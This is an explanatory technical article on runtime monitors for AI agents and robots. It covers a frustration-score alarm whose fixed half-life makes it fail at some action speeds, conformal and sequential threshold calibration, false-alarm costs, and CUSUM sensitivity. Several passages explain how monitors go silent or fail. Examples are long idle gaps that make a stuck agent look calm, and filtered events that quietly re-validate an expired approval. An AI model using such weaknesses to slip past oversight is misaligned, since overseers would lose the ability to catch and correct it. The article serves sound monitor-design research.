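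An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in a loop. It picks an action, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result and picks the next action. Agents sometimes get stuck, and a monitor can interrupt them so that they reconsider or a person steps in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) looked for the right moments to interrupt agents that were fixing software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports. One signal was a "frustration" score, a running tally of recent trouble that rises when the agent runs into errors and doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

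The decay time comes from an engine that tracks eighteen emotions, each as a number between 0 and 1. The patent specification, *HEART* (Modgil, 2026), gives each emotion its own half-life for returning to a baseline, which for frustration is 150 seconds. It lists clinical assessment and adaptive education among the engine's uses. Modgil based the engine's constants on psychological assumptions and never tuned them on agents, so the 150 seconds is neither derived nor calibrated for monitoring them.

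### How the score rises and decays

Leaving out the engine's finer features, such as interactions between emotions, the update after each action is

new score = baseline + (old score − baseline) × 2^(−gap / 150) + input from the latest action

The gap is the number of seconds since the previous action. The score can't exceed 1, and the alarm is on whenever the score is 0.7 or more.

Suppose the baseline is 0.1, every action fails, and each failure adds 0.1. (Single events typically moved the engine's scores by 0.05 to 0.2.)

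| Failed actions so far | Score with 1-second gaps | Score with 60-second gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

When actions are 1 second apart, the alarm turns on at the seventh failure. At 60 seconds apart, the score loses about a quarter of its height above the baseline between actions. It levels off at 0.51, so the alarm never turns on, even if the agent keeps failing.

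The alarm is also slow to clear when actions come quickly. A score of 1 takes 88 seconds to fall below 0.7. At one action per second, the agent would need 88 actions in a row without an error, but most of the runs Modgil studied had only 25 to 70 actions.

### A near-constant alarm and a clock that never ran

In the first paper, Modgil replayed five recorded runs through the monitor. The frustration score reached its ceiling within the first 12 to 21 actions and stayed there, and the alarm was on for 39% to 83% of actions. Modgil called this the "State Saturation Trap" and attributed it to the agents accumulating modelled frustration without recovering.

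After releasing the paper, Modgil audited the code and found that the replay had passed zero to the engine as the elapsed time before every action. Since 2⁰ is 1, the score had never decayed. The component that reported the agent's actions to the engine also had no way to register a recovery. The score could only rise, so the share of actions with the alarm on was the share of the run left after the score crossed 0.7. The lack of recovery came from the monitoring code and was not evidence about the agents.

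Modgil corrected the first paper and used the mistake as the starting point for a second. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) examines what the alarm would have done with a working clock. Because the recordings don't preserve the original timing, Modgil replayed 20 runs, the original five and 15 more, with the actions in each run evenly spaced, and tested nine gaps between 0 and 600 seconds.

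With assumed gaps between actions of 1 second or less, the alarm was nearly constant in all 20 runs, staying on for a median of 18 actions per run. With gaps of 60 seconds or more, it was effectively silent. In every run, the switch happened at a gap between 1 and 30 seconds. The agents' actions and errors were the same in every replay, so the assumed gap alone determined how the monitor failed.

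In the simplified formula, only the ratio of the gap between actions to the half-life matters. A half-life of 150 seconds spans 150 actions at one per second, but only two and a half at one per minute. Replaying a run with longer gaps has the same effect as shortening the half-life, so the sweep also shows roughly what other half-lives would have done. A shorter half-life would not have fully solved the problem, because the runs switched at different gaps. A value that suited one run could have left the alarm stuck on in another and silent in a third.

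Modgil concludes that a monitor of this type can't pick out moments, whatever the pace of work. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because near a run's switching point an alarm might go on and off as errors come and go, as a useful alarm should. Modgil predicted such flicker in replays with uneven gaps, but the planned replays did not support this. An exploratory replay did show flicker, though Modgil says the result needs confirmation.

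### How fast agents act

To find realistic gaps between actions, Modgil ran a small agent loop five times and logged the time of each action. The loop used the model gpt-5.4-mini, made one tool call per turn and worked on small code repositories. The median gap was 1.53 seconds, and 90% of gaps were no longer than 2.33 seconds.

Modgil places the 1.53-second gap "firmly" among those that cause constant alarms. The sweep alone doesn't quite show that, since it puts 1.53 seconds just inside the range where runs switch. But Modgil also ran the monitor live, with the decay working and the real gaps, and the alarm was on for 25 of 32 actions. At this pace, a working clock makes little difference, because even after 70 actions with no new errors, a score would keep about 60% of its height above the baseline.

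Agents in everyday use are slower. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The model's part of a step took a median of 5.7 seconds, and the average tool call took 16.8 seconds. The average request took 4.3 minutes and 8.8 calls to the model, or about 29 seconds per call. The 4% of tool calls that took longer than a minute made up 85% of total tool time.

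Many real gaps fall between 1 and 30 seconds, where the alarm can fail in either direction, and a few are far longer. *Bistable by Construction* acknowledges that its measured pace is a lower bound and that it did not measure the deployments most likely to fall in the 1-to-30-second range.

Waiting for people makes the gaps even more uneven. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), which analyses agents at production scale, reports that when an agent asks its user a question, the median gap before the next request to the model is 47 seconds, but one gap in a hundred exceeds 25 minutes. With a 150-second half-life, the score keeps 80% of its height above the baseline after 47 seconds and less than 0.1% after 25 minutes. A stuck agent could therefore look calm again just because its user took a long time to reply.

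*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that most idle periods in a trace of 35,037 coding-agent sessions lasted 1 to 10 minutes. The monitor's score would fall to 76% of its initial value after one minute of idling and to 6% after ten.

A technical change unrelated to safety can also move the gap. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* measured 51 output tokens (short pieces of text) per second from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 21 from the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The median step in *TraceLab* is 214 tokens, which the smaller model would take about 4 seconds to write and the larger one about 10. In some of Modgil's runs, the alarm probably turns off at a gap between those two values. In such a run, replacing the smaller model with the larger, better one could turn off the alarm even if the agent made the same mistakes.

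### Separating the clock from the emotions

Modgil tested whether the emotion engine's eighteen dimensions and many interacting rules were to blame for these results by building two much simpler monitors, which received only a record of which actions had produced errors. One was a counter that rises with each error and decays with elapsed time. The other was a cumulative sum, which also rises with errors but subtracts a fixed amount at every action, however long the action took. Modgil also tested an alarm on the original frustration score that sounds only when the score crosses 0.7 from below, and can't sound again until the score has fallen below 0.5.

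| Monitor | Gaps of 0 to 1 second | Gaps of 60 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration score, alarm on at 0.7 or more | Near-constant alarm in all 20 runs | Effectively silent |
| Simple counter, decay by the clock | Near-constant alarm in all 20 runs at 0 seconds, and in 18 of the 19 that reached the threshold at 1 second | Never reaches the threshold |
| Cumulative sum, counted per action | Same alarms at every gap | Same alarms at every gap |
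| Frustration score, alarm on upward crossing | 0 to 3 alarms per run | 0 to 3 alarms per run |

The simple counter has no emotions but fails in the same way, which is good evidence that the fault comes from combining a decay measured in seconds with actions that arrive at an unpredictable pace. Modgil predicted that the counter would switch between 1 and 30 seconds in every run, as the emotion engine did, but it did so in only 16 of 20. Three runs with many errors switched later, and the run with the fewest errors switched earlier.

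The cumulative sum's result follows directly from its formula, which doesn't include elapsed time. It shows that the monitor behaves consistently at any pace, but not that it raises alarms at useful moments.

The upward-crossing alarm improves on the original at short gaps. In the live run it sounded once, when the score jumped from 0.603 to 0.750, while the original alarm stayed on for most of the run. Both alarms use the same score and threshold of 0.7, so the original stayed on because it reported a continuing high score as a series of separate events.

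However, Modgil overstates the case in calling this the correct approach at any pace. If the gaps are so long that the score never reaches 0.7, neither alarm sounds. If the gaps are short, the score falls too slowly for the new alarm to sound again soon. With a baseline of 0.1, a score of 1 takes about 175 seconds to fall below 0.5. At 1.53 seconds per action, the agent would need about 115 actions without an error before the alarm could sound again. In a run of 25 to 70 actions, it would report the first cluster of errors and miss any later one.

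Modgil tried three other alarms that respond to changes in the score, and two of them did badly. One was meant to detect sudden acceleration but never sounded, because its threshold of 0.3 was too large for an engine whose scores typically move by 0.05 to 0.2 per event. Another was meant to detect a high score that had stopped falling, and it was on for 26% to 88% of the actions after the score reached its ceiling. Modgil set all the thresholds before seeing any results and left them unchanged. This protects against tuning the alarms to fit the test, but it also makes the acceleration alarm's failure weak evidence against acceleration as a signal.

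### Predicting where the alarm fails

A designer can estimate the switching point without running a sweep. Suppose the score stands exactly at the threshold. During one gap it loses

(threshold − baseline) × (1 − 2^(−gap / half-life))

If the average action adds at least this much, the score stays up and the alarm stays on. If it adds less, the score sinks. Writing r for the average input per action, setting the two equal and solving for the gap gives

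critical gap = −half-life × log₂(1 − r / (threshold − baseline))

The critical gap is about 11 seconds with a half-life of 150 seconds, a threshold of 0.7, a baseline of 0.1 and an average input of 0.03. The gap doubles if the half-life doubles, and slightly more than doubles if the average input doubles.

Modgil computed r from each run's recorded events, so the formula had no constants left to adjust. It predicted critical gaps of 5.6 to 13.4 seconds, which is the right order of magnitude. But the sweep had narrowed each run's switching point to an interval between two tested gaps, and the prediction fell inside that interval for only 8 of the 20 runs.

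One reason is that the score can't go above 1. Once it reaches 1, further errors have no effect, and this discarded up to 67% of a run's input. Modgil therefore recalculated r from the part of each run before the score reached 1, but this reduced the number of correct predictions to 6.

The more basic problem is that an average ignores how the errors are spaced. If an agent takes 12 actions, 30 seconds apart, and four are errors that add 0.2 each, the average input is 0.067 per action. That is less than the 0.078 the score loses per gap at the threshold, so the formula predicts no alarm. The prediction is correct if the errors fall on every third action, because the score then peaks at 0.58. If all four come in a row, the score reaches 0.76 and the alarm goes off. Stuck agents tend to make errors in bunches, so the formula is least reliable in the situation the monitor is meant to detect.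 Modgil stopped here rather than adding terms until the formula fitted.

The formula is still useful as a warning. Anyone who knows the half-life, the threshold and the approximate error rate can quickly calculate the critical gap and compare it with the agent's logs. Doing this for the 150-second half-life would have shown a designer that the alarm could work only within a narrow range of speeds.

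### Seconds or actions

The obvious fix is to make the score decay with each action rather than over time. The right choice depends on what makes the evidence go out of date. An agent that has failed six times in a row is just as stuck after a slow download, so its errors should lose weight as it does more work. It made sense for the phone-network monitor described earlier to measure the age of its data in seconds, because a network changes whether or not an agent is acting on it.

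Limits counted in steps also depend on the environment, though this is easy to miss. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents software for connecting monitors to agents and demonstrates it with a rule for an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may carry out a repair only if someone approved it within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. Ferrando calls both numbers illustrative and says a real deployment would have to derive its own.

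In this system, an attempted action counts as one step and its successful completion as another, while some other events don't count at all. If an engineer filters out diagnostic events to reduce clutter, fewer steps separate the approval from the repair, so an expired approval becomes valid again. This relaxes the safety rule without changing the six-step limit. Ferrando adds that a rule about freshness in physical time would need timestamps, because six steps could take seconds or hours.

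### How far the evidence goes

Modgil alone designed the emotion engine, built the monitor and ran all the tests, and has applied for a patent on the engine. Because the results count against the monitor, wishful thinking is less of a concern than the narrow range of the tests. All 20 recorded runs came from one family of models in one format, and the only other clock-based monitor was the simple counter. Modgil lists a companion paper, *SoK: Clocks, Counts, and Evidence Floors in Stateful Runtime Monitoring of AI Agents*, as forthcoming. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

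The central result follows from the update formula, and anyone can check it with a calculator, so it needs less outside support than most. Replication would be more valuable for empirical questions, such as how many monitors in use have this fault. Modgil says that clock-based averages with fixed half-lives are common in production monitoring, but does not survey them.

Modgil wrote down predictions before running the tests, but the evidence for this is weak for the replays with uneven gaps. The files were not under version control, and their timestamps put the predictions only four minutes before the results. Such replays take little computing time, so it is plausible that the predictions came first.

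Revised versions of both papers appeared on October 9, 2026. The second paper had reported a rank correlation of 0.53 across runs, where 1 is a perfect match, between the switching points of the emotion engine and the simple counter. The revision withdraws this as evidence of a shared mechanism, because runs with more errors switch at longer gaps in both monitors, and that alone would produce a correlation.

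Another correction concerns a logging tool that Modgil released so others could time their own Claude Code sessions. The first version recorded only successful tool calls. This didn't affect the paper's numbers, which came from a different logger. But a frustration monitor that relied on this tool would have missed every failed command, so its score could have stayed low whatever its half-life.

### When people would step in

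Modgil also compared the alarms with human judgment. For the first paper, three trained annotators followed the same written instructions to mark where they would interrupt one 56-action run, and they marked eight, six and fifteen actions. Their agreement was 0.047 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The best-matched pair agreed moderately, while another pair agreed less than chance would predict.

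At least two annotators agreed on nine of the actions. In the second paper, the four alarms that respond to changes in the score matched two of these nine. Both matches came from the alarm that detects a high score that has stopped falling. Modgil does not count them because an alarm that is on so often will match something by luck. The upward-crossing alarm matched none, but it sounds at most three times in a run, so it could hardly have done well on this test.

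Language models asked to judge the same run did little better. Modgil found that a small model never recommended an interruption. Larger models reached F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.40, but only when they could see the whole run, and at up to 90 times the cost.

Repairing the alarm therefore did not make it go off when people would step in. But the comparison can't show whether the alarm's timing was bad, because it used only one annotated run and the three annotators agreed too little to provide a usable standard.

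Researchers can avoid needing such a standard by measuring what interruptions achieve, much as the defibrillator trials counted deaths instead of asking cardiologists when they would have given a shock. This is far easier with coding agents than with patients, because researchers can run the same task many times with different monitor settings. *Cadence* (2026) judges monitors by how many of 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite the agent solves. It found that monitors which inspect the agent after a fixed number of steps give too much guidance at some times and too little at others, so a delay counted in actions can also be wrong. Its own monitor inspects more or less often depending on how well the agent is doing, and it raised the rate of solved tasks by up to 25% compared with unmonitored agents.

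## Failure alarms for robots and language models: thresholds with statistical guarantees

Modgil picked the frustration alarm's threshold of 0.7 in advance, without knowing how many false alarms it would cause. A designer who has recordings of safe runs can instead choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold from it. Several monitors from 2026 do this for robots and language models, with a mathematical guarantee about the false-alarm rate. The guarantee depends on assumptions that often fail in use, and even when it holds, the false-alarm rate may be too high for the job.

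### Ranking safe runs

Statisticians call the simplest method conformal calibration:

1. Collect n runs that ended safely, and record the highest risk score in each.
2. Sort these peak scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate α, calculate (n + 1) × (1 − α), and round up to a whole number.
4. Use the peak score at that rank as the threshold. The alarm sounds when a new run's score exceeds it.

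Suppose there are 19 safe runs, and the three highest peaks are 0.58, 0.63 and 0.71. For an α of 10%, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is 0.63. If the next safe run is like the others, its peak is equally likely to land in any of the 20 possible positions among the sorted peaks. Two of those positions are above 0.63, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20. For an α of 5%, the threshold is 0.71. For 1%, the rank would be 20, but there are only 19 peaks, so the monitor could never sound an alarm.

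The calculation works without a theory of what the score measures, but it assumes that the runs are "exchangeable", meaning that the new run and the old ones were equally likely to come in any order. A new task or a worn gripper can break this assumption.

The rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 19 runs and an α of 5%, the true false-alarm rate will be above 5% in 38% of cases and above 10% in 14%, because some sets of 19 happen to contain only low scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a designer who wants 95% confidence in a 5% limit needs at least 59 independent safe runs. The highest of 59 peaks is too low a threshold only if all 59 fall in the bottom 95% of peaks from safe runs, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

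| Chosen false-alarm rate | Fewest safe runs for the rate to hold on average | Fewest for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

In one test of a web agent, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases. These were too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate with 95% confidence, so the procedure set no threshold.

### Counting whole runs

A monitor that checks an agent at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao shows that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm over five independent checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Similarly, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that confidence estimates can be accurate at each step and still wrong about the whole run. Using each run's peak score avoids the problem, because each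 run then counts once, however many steps it has.

Steps can also affect each other through the monitor itself. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance. A separate model predicts from sensor readings how many operating cycles a machine has left. That number can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one per cycle, so the monitor compares each prediction with the last few it accepted. If they differ by more than a threshold, the monitor rejects the prediction and passes the decision to a person. Later predictions are then compared with older ones, so one rejection can lead to a series of them.

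Arunkumar and colleagues first calibrated the thresholds as if the readings were independent, aiming to reject 5% of readings from normal operation. On simulated data from 100 jet engines, a monitor that stored five predictions rejected 14.0%. They then ran the whole monitor on complete engine histories and widened the thresholds until the average share of rejected readings met the target. This cut the rate to 3.4%. Without this correction, a monitor that stored 30 predictions rejected only 2.7%, so whether the correction was needed depended on another constant, the number of predictions stored.

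### Betting against a model

A sequential test builds up evidence during a run, and its alarm level follows from α alone. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains such a test as a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at each step on what will happen next. Every bet must be fair, meaning the wealth can't grow on average if the model of normal operation is right. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%.

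The threshold is 1/α because fair bets limit how often the monitor's wealth can get that high. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If the monitor stopped betting at 20 and more than 5% of normal runs got that far, its average wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which fair bets rule out. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the run lasts, so the monitor can check after every step and still keep the probability of a false alarm during a normal run at or below α.

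In one example, an agent on a line of squares tries to step right, and its chance of success under the model is between 65% and 85%. A bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. Even at 85%, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the wealth does not grow on average if the model is right. If wind from the left raises the true chance to 95%, the average multiplier is 1.065, and the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 67 attempts.

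This test needs no calibration runs, but its guarantee assumes that normal operation stays within the model's range, which somebody has to supply. An alarm means only that the model is wrong, which can happen without any danger. In the example, the agent's steps to the right were succeeding more often than the model allowed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a monitor that tests a robot's learned safety certificate, a function of the robot's state that should not rise on average. An alarm from that monitor is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of an accident.

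### A comparison on mathematical problems

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two approaches on language models. A second model, the verifier, reads a solution as it appears and estimates after each step whether it is correct. Their monitor sounds an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

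(safe calibration runs flagged + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 safe runs and an α of 5%, the threshold may flag four of them. This is the rule used for ranking the peaks, reversed because low scores are now the bad ones. A stricter version of the monitor puts an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate, as in the right-hand column of the table above, but with a different formula.

The sequential tests came from *E-valuator* (2025), which learns its bets from data. At each step, it estimates how many times more likely the verifier's scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. One version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α. The bets would be fair if the ratio were exact, but errors in estimating it can make them unfair.

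Schirmer and colleagues tested all the monitors on solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Both versions of the single threshold kept false alarms within their limits. The sequential test with the 1/α alarm level exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions when α was 5% or 10%, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios. Another version of *E-valuator*, which sets its alarm level from a separate set of successful runs, stayed within its limits. So without a reliable model of normal operation, the sequential test needs calibration runs too.

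The single thresholds caught about as many wrong solutions as the sequential tests that stayed within their limits, and caught them earlier, after about half of the steps. The difference in speed is a little hard to interpret because each monitor's average delay covers only the solutions it caught. A monitor that also catches some difficult cases near the end will look slower.

The guarantee assumes that new problems and solutions resemble the calibration set. In this experiment both came from the same collection of problems, so the method was tested under favourable conditions, and the results give little evidence of how it would perform in a different use. Schirmer and colleagues also warn that the monitor is only as good as its verifier. At a false-alarm limit of around 30%, replacing the verifier with Mistral's own confidence in the words it produced reduced the share of wrong solutions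 caught from over 90% to about 50%.

A designer can use the same method to limit missed failures instead, given enough examples of failures. But with only one threshold, a designer who sets it to guarantee a limit on misses can't also control the false-alarm rate.

### When conditions change

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested failure alarms on simulated robot arms. Each arm was controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One alarm followed the design of SAFE, an earlier monitor that predicts failure from the control model's internal activity. The researchers set its threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data, but the rate on test data was 26.5%, averaged over three training runs.

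The threshold was an ordinary validation setting without a formal guarantee, so this doesn't refute conformal calibration. But a formal guarantee might not have helped, because the researchers tested on held-out tasks, and runs of a new task aren't exchangeable with runs of the old ones. Gao saw a smaller shift in an agent test, where thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0%.

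Breaking the assumption doesn't always do so much damage. Arunkumar and colleagues simulated fleets of machines whose predictions had smoothly varying errors, calibrated the monitor on 50 of them, and then used it on machines that kept switching between six operating conditions. In ten repetitions with 400 machines each, the monitor rejected an average of 4.0% of normal readings, below the 5% target, and 6.1% in the worst repetition. When they calibrated it on the switching machines instead, the average was 2.7% and the worst repetition 4.6%. The mismatch made the monitor noticeably worse, but the original calibration was conservative enough to keep the average below the target, although the mathematics didn't guarantee this.

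A monitor can also keep recalibrating after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) starts with a conformal threshold and adjusts it after each successful attempt, aiming for a 10% false alarm rate. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when there are nine successes without an alarm for every false alarm, which is a rate of 10%.

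This rule keeps the overall false-alarm rate within 21/N of the target after N successes, for any score between 0 and 1 and any kind of drift. That margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, so the guarantee is of little use early on.

The researchers tested the rule on simulated arms while they dimmed the lights, recoloured objects, moved the camera or made the arm behave as if worn. Conditions changed every 60 attempts, without any signal to the monitor. The rule's false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% in all six sets of tests. For SAFE with a fixed threshold, the rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%. SAFE also uses a different score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the threshold.

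When the lighting and the objects both changed, the updated threshold had a false alarm rate of 19% to 37%. The guarantee covers the rate over the whole history, not under each condition, so a long period with few false alarms can offset one with many. Many attempts also failed when both changed, up to 78% in one set of tests, which left few successes to learn from.

Updating the threshold after every attempt made the monitor miss most failures. If 40% of attempts fail and the monitor correctly flags them, a rule that aims for alarms on 10% of all attempts will keep raising the threshold. In one set of tests, this cut false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when the threshold was updated only after successes.

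Updating also depends on learning how each attempt would have ended. That was possible in these tests because an alarm never stopped the robot. In real use an alarm often would, and the outcome would stay unknown, as with the phone-network monitor that blocked actions.

No threshold works if the score no longer distinguishes failures from successes. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms through monitors, switching the task or the control model partway. On the original task, a failing run scored higher than a successful run of the same task 62% of the time. After the switch this fell to 54%, where 50% is chance. Refitting the last layer of the monitor's network after every run raised it to 66%. These recordings can't be used to estimate real false-alarm rates, because each test had only five calibration runs. Limiting false alarms to 10% requires at least nine,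 so they set the limit at 50%.

### How many false alarms are worth having

A monitor can keep to its chosen rate and still do more harm than good. *RESCUE* includes a formula for the false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting a robot costs exactly as much as leaving it alone. If p is the share of attempts that fail, and d is the share of those failures that the monitor catches, then

break-even rate = p / (1 − p) × d × (time saved per caught failure) / (extra cost of a false alarm)

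Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure all losses in resets and assume that the time taken by a typical successful attempt is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. A failed attempt needs a reset whether or not the monitor detects the failure, so an early alarm saves only time. A false alarm causes an unnecessary reset and an unnecessary new attempt.

One of their monitors sounds when the arm has stopped making progress. Out of 1,000 attempts by the control model OpenVLA-OFT, about 137 fail, and this monitor catches 121 of them. It stops them at step 133 on average, 87 steps before the time limit of 220. Each early stop saves the equivalent of 0.09 resets, or about 10.8 resets in total. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.24 resets: 1 for the reset itself, plus 0.30 for completing the task from a fresh start, minus 0.06 for the time not spent finishing the interrupted attempt. The savings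 therefore offset fewer than nine false alarms among 863 successful attempts, or 1.0%. The researchers set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5, another control model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures the monitor catches | 88% | 52% |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
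| Break-even rate for an ideal detector | 2.78–3.32% | 2.02–2.39% |

Even for the ideal detector in the last row, which recognizes every doomed attempt at its first step, false alarms would be tolerable on only about 2% to 3.3% of successful attempts. A guaranteed false alarm rate of 5% would therefore be too high for these robots, however well the monitor detected failures.

These percentages don't apply to safety monitors in general. The experiments were simulations, the researchers chose the costs, and in all 262 failures the robot ran out of time. The conclusion about the progress monitor held when they valued a successful attempt at anything from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, but they did not include damage. If each undetected failure also did damage worth one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the progress monitor's break-even rate with OpenVLA-OFT would rise from 1% to about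 11%.

The break-even rate also depends on how often the robot fails. When the researchers weakened the control model until 34% of attempts failed, the SAFE-style alarm saved slightly more time than it wasted. If only 1% of attempts failed and the timings stayed similar, even the ideal detector would break even at a false-alarm rate of only about 0.2%. A threshold that saves time on an early version of a robot can therefore waste time on a more reliable version, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

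A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a short scripted recovery movement instead of a reset. This change reduced the monitors' net cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, although no monitor was clearly better than leaving the robot alone under the main test conditions. The researchers also tried choosing each threshold to minimize cost on validation data. In five of eight cases, the resulting monitor never sounded an alarm on the test data.

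A fixed time limit, the oldest kind of constant, did surprisingly well. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168 required 0.004 more resets per completed task than never intervening, a difference well within the margin of error. The progress monitor required 0.084 more than never intervening.

### What remains to be chosen

These methods replace one chosen constant, the alarm threshold, with a derived one. The designer still has to choose α, and the break-even formula shows that the right value depends on failure rates and costs that the calibration data may not contain.

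The designer must also decide what the guarantee covers. In the monitor that Cao and colleagues describe, α applies to each episode separately, not to a whole day's work. The monitor also has an optional constant that adjusts the alarm level over a fixed number of steps, and the designer chooses both the constant and the number of steps. Values of 1 or more make early alarms harder to trigger and preserve the guarantee, while values below 1 allow earlier detection but also more false alarms.

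The choice of calibration runs matters at least as much. Nineteen runs are enough for a 5% threshold only if they represent the tasks, equipment and pace of work that the monitor will face, which the designer has to judge in advance.

Once a monitor's thresholds are calibrated, most of the remaining constants are inside the score. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that sets both of its alarm thresholds from safe runs by conformal calibration. This calibration doesn't set the smoothing weight or the window of recent steps used in the risk score. It also doesn't set two constants used in training, which are the horizon for how far ahead of a hazard to look for warning signs and the decay time for how much the earlier signs count.

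The guarantee on false alarms would hold even for a score made of random numbers, which at an α of 5% would catch about 5% of failures. A bad constant inside the score therefore does harm by making the monitor miss failures. If Modgil's frustration score had reached its ceiling of 1 in enough of the safe runs, conformal calibration would have set the threshold at 1. The alarm that had sounded almost constantly would then never have sounded, and its false-alarm rate would have been zero.

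## How sensitivity analysis tests a monitor's constants

Sensitivity analysis can test the constants inside a monitor's score by varying them in a planned way, whereas conformal calibration leaves them unchanged. Modellers use sensitivity analysis to learn which inputs they need to measure better and which they can safely hold constant, and *The future of sensitivity analysis* notes that some guidelines for good modelling now require it. A test of a safety monitor should vary both the monitor's constants and the conditions in which it works, and measure false alarms, misses and delay.

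### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is simple enough to test with a calculator. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. After each reading, the monitor calculates

new sum = old sum + reading − k, or 0 if that is negative

Each reading is a distance from the normal average, in standard deviations of the noise. The monitor subtracts an allowance, k, from each reading and adds the result to a running sum. The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches the threshold h. With k at 0.5, readings of 0.9, 1.4, −0.3 and 2.0 give sums of 0.4, 1.3, 0.5 and 2.0.

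Once the designer has chosen the size of shift to look for, theory determines k. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the target shift, because no other value detects that shift faster for the same rate of false alarms. For a shift of one unit, k is 0.5. The designer then picks h to get an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The average run length is the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a real shift. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

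average run length = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. The added 1.166 allows for the sum overshooting its limits, which happens because the sum moves in jumps.

Suppose k is 0.5 and h is 5. With no shift, Δ is −0.5 and b is 6.166, so the run length is (476.3 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5, or about 938 readings between false alarms. After a one-unit shift, Δ is +0.5 and the formula gives 10.3 readings. The software company SAS publishes run lengths of 931 and 10.4, calculated by a more exact numerical method.

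In the same tables, each extra unit of h almost triples the time between false alarms and adds two readings to the time needed to detect a one-unit shift. At an h of 4, 5 and 6, the time between false alarms is 335, 931 and 2,553 readings respectively, and the detection time is 8.4, 10.4 and 12.4 readings.

### What happens when conditions change

Suppose the monitor moves to a place where the noise is 20% greater, or where the normal average is 0.2 units higher than the designer assumed, and nobody adjusts k or h. Siegmund's formula still applies if we express every quantity in units of the new noise. For example, with 20% more noise, an h of 5 becomes 5/1.2, or about 4.17.

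| Conditions | Readings between false alarms | False alarms per 1,000 readings | Readings to detect a one-unit shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 938 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| 20% more noise | 229 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| Baseline 0.2 too high | 199 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Both | 86 | 11.7 | 7.7 |

At one reading a minute, false alarms would go from one every 16 hours to one every hour and a half. Yet detection speed, shown in the last column, hardly changes or even improves. A tester who measured only detection speed would conclude that the monitor still worked well after both changes.

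The direction of a change matters too. If the baseline were 0.2 lower than assumed instead of higher, false alarms would be about 5,700 readings apart, but the monitor would take 15 readings to detect a one-unit shift. This fault is harder to notice because the monitor raises fewer false alarms.

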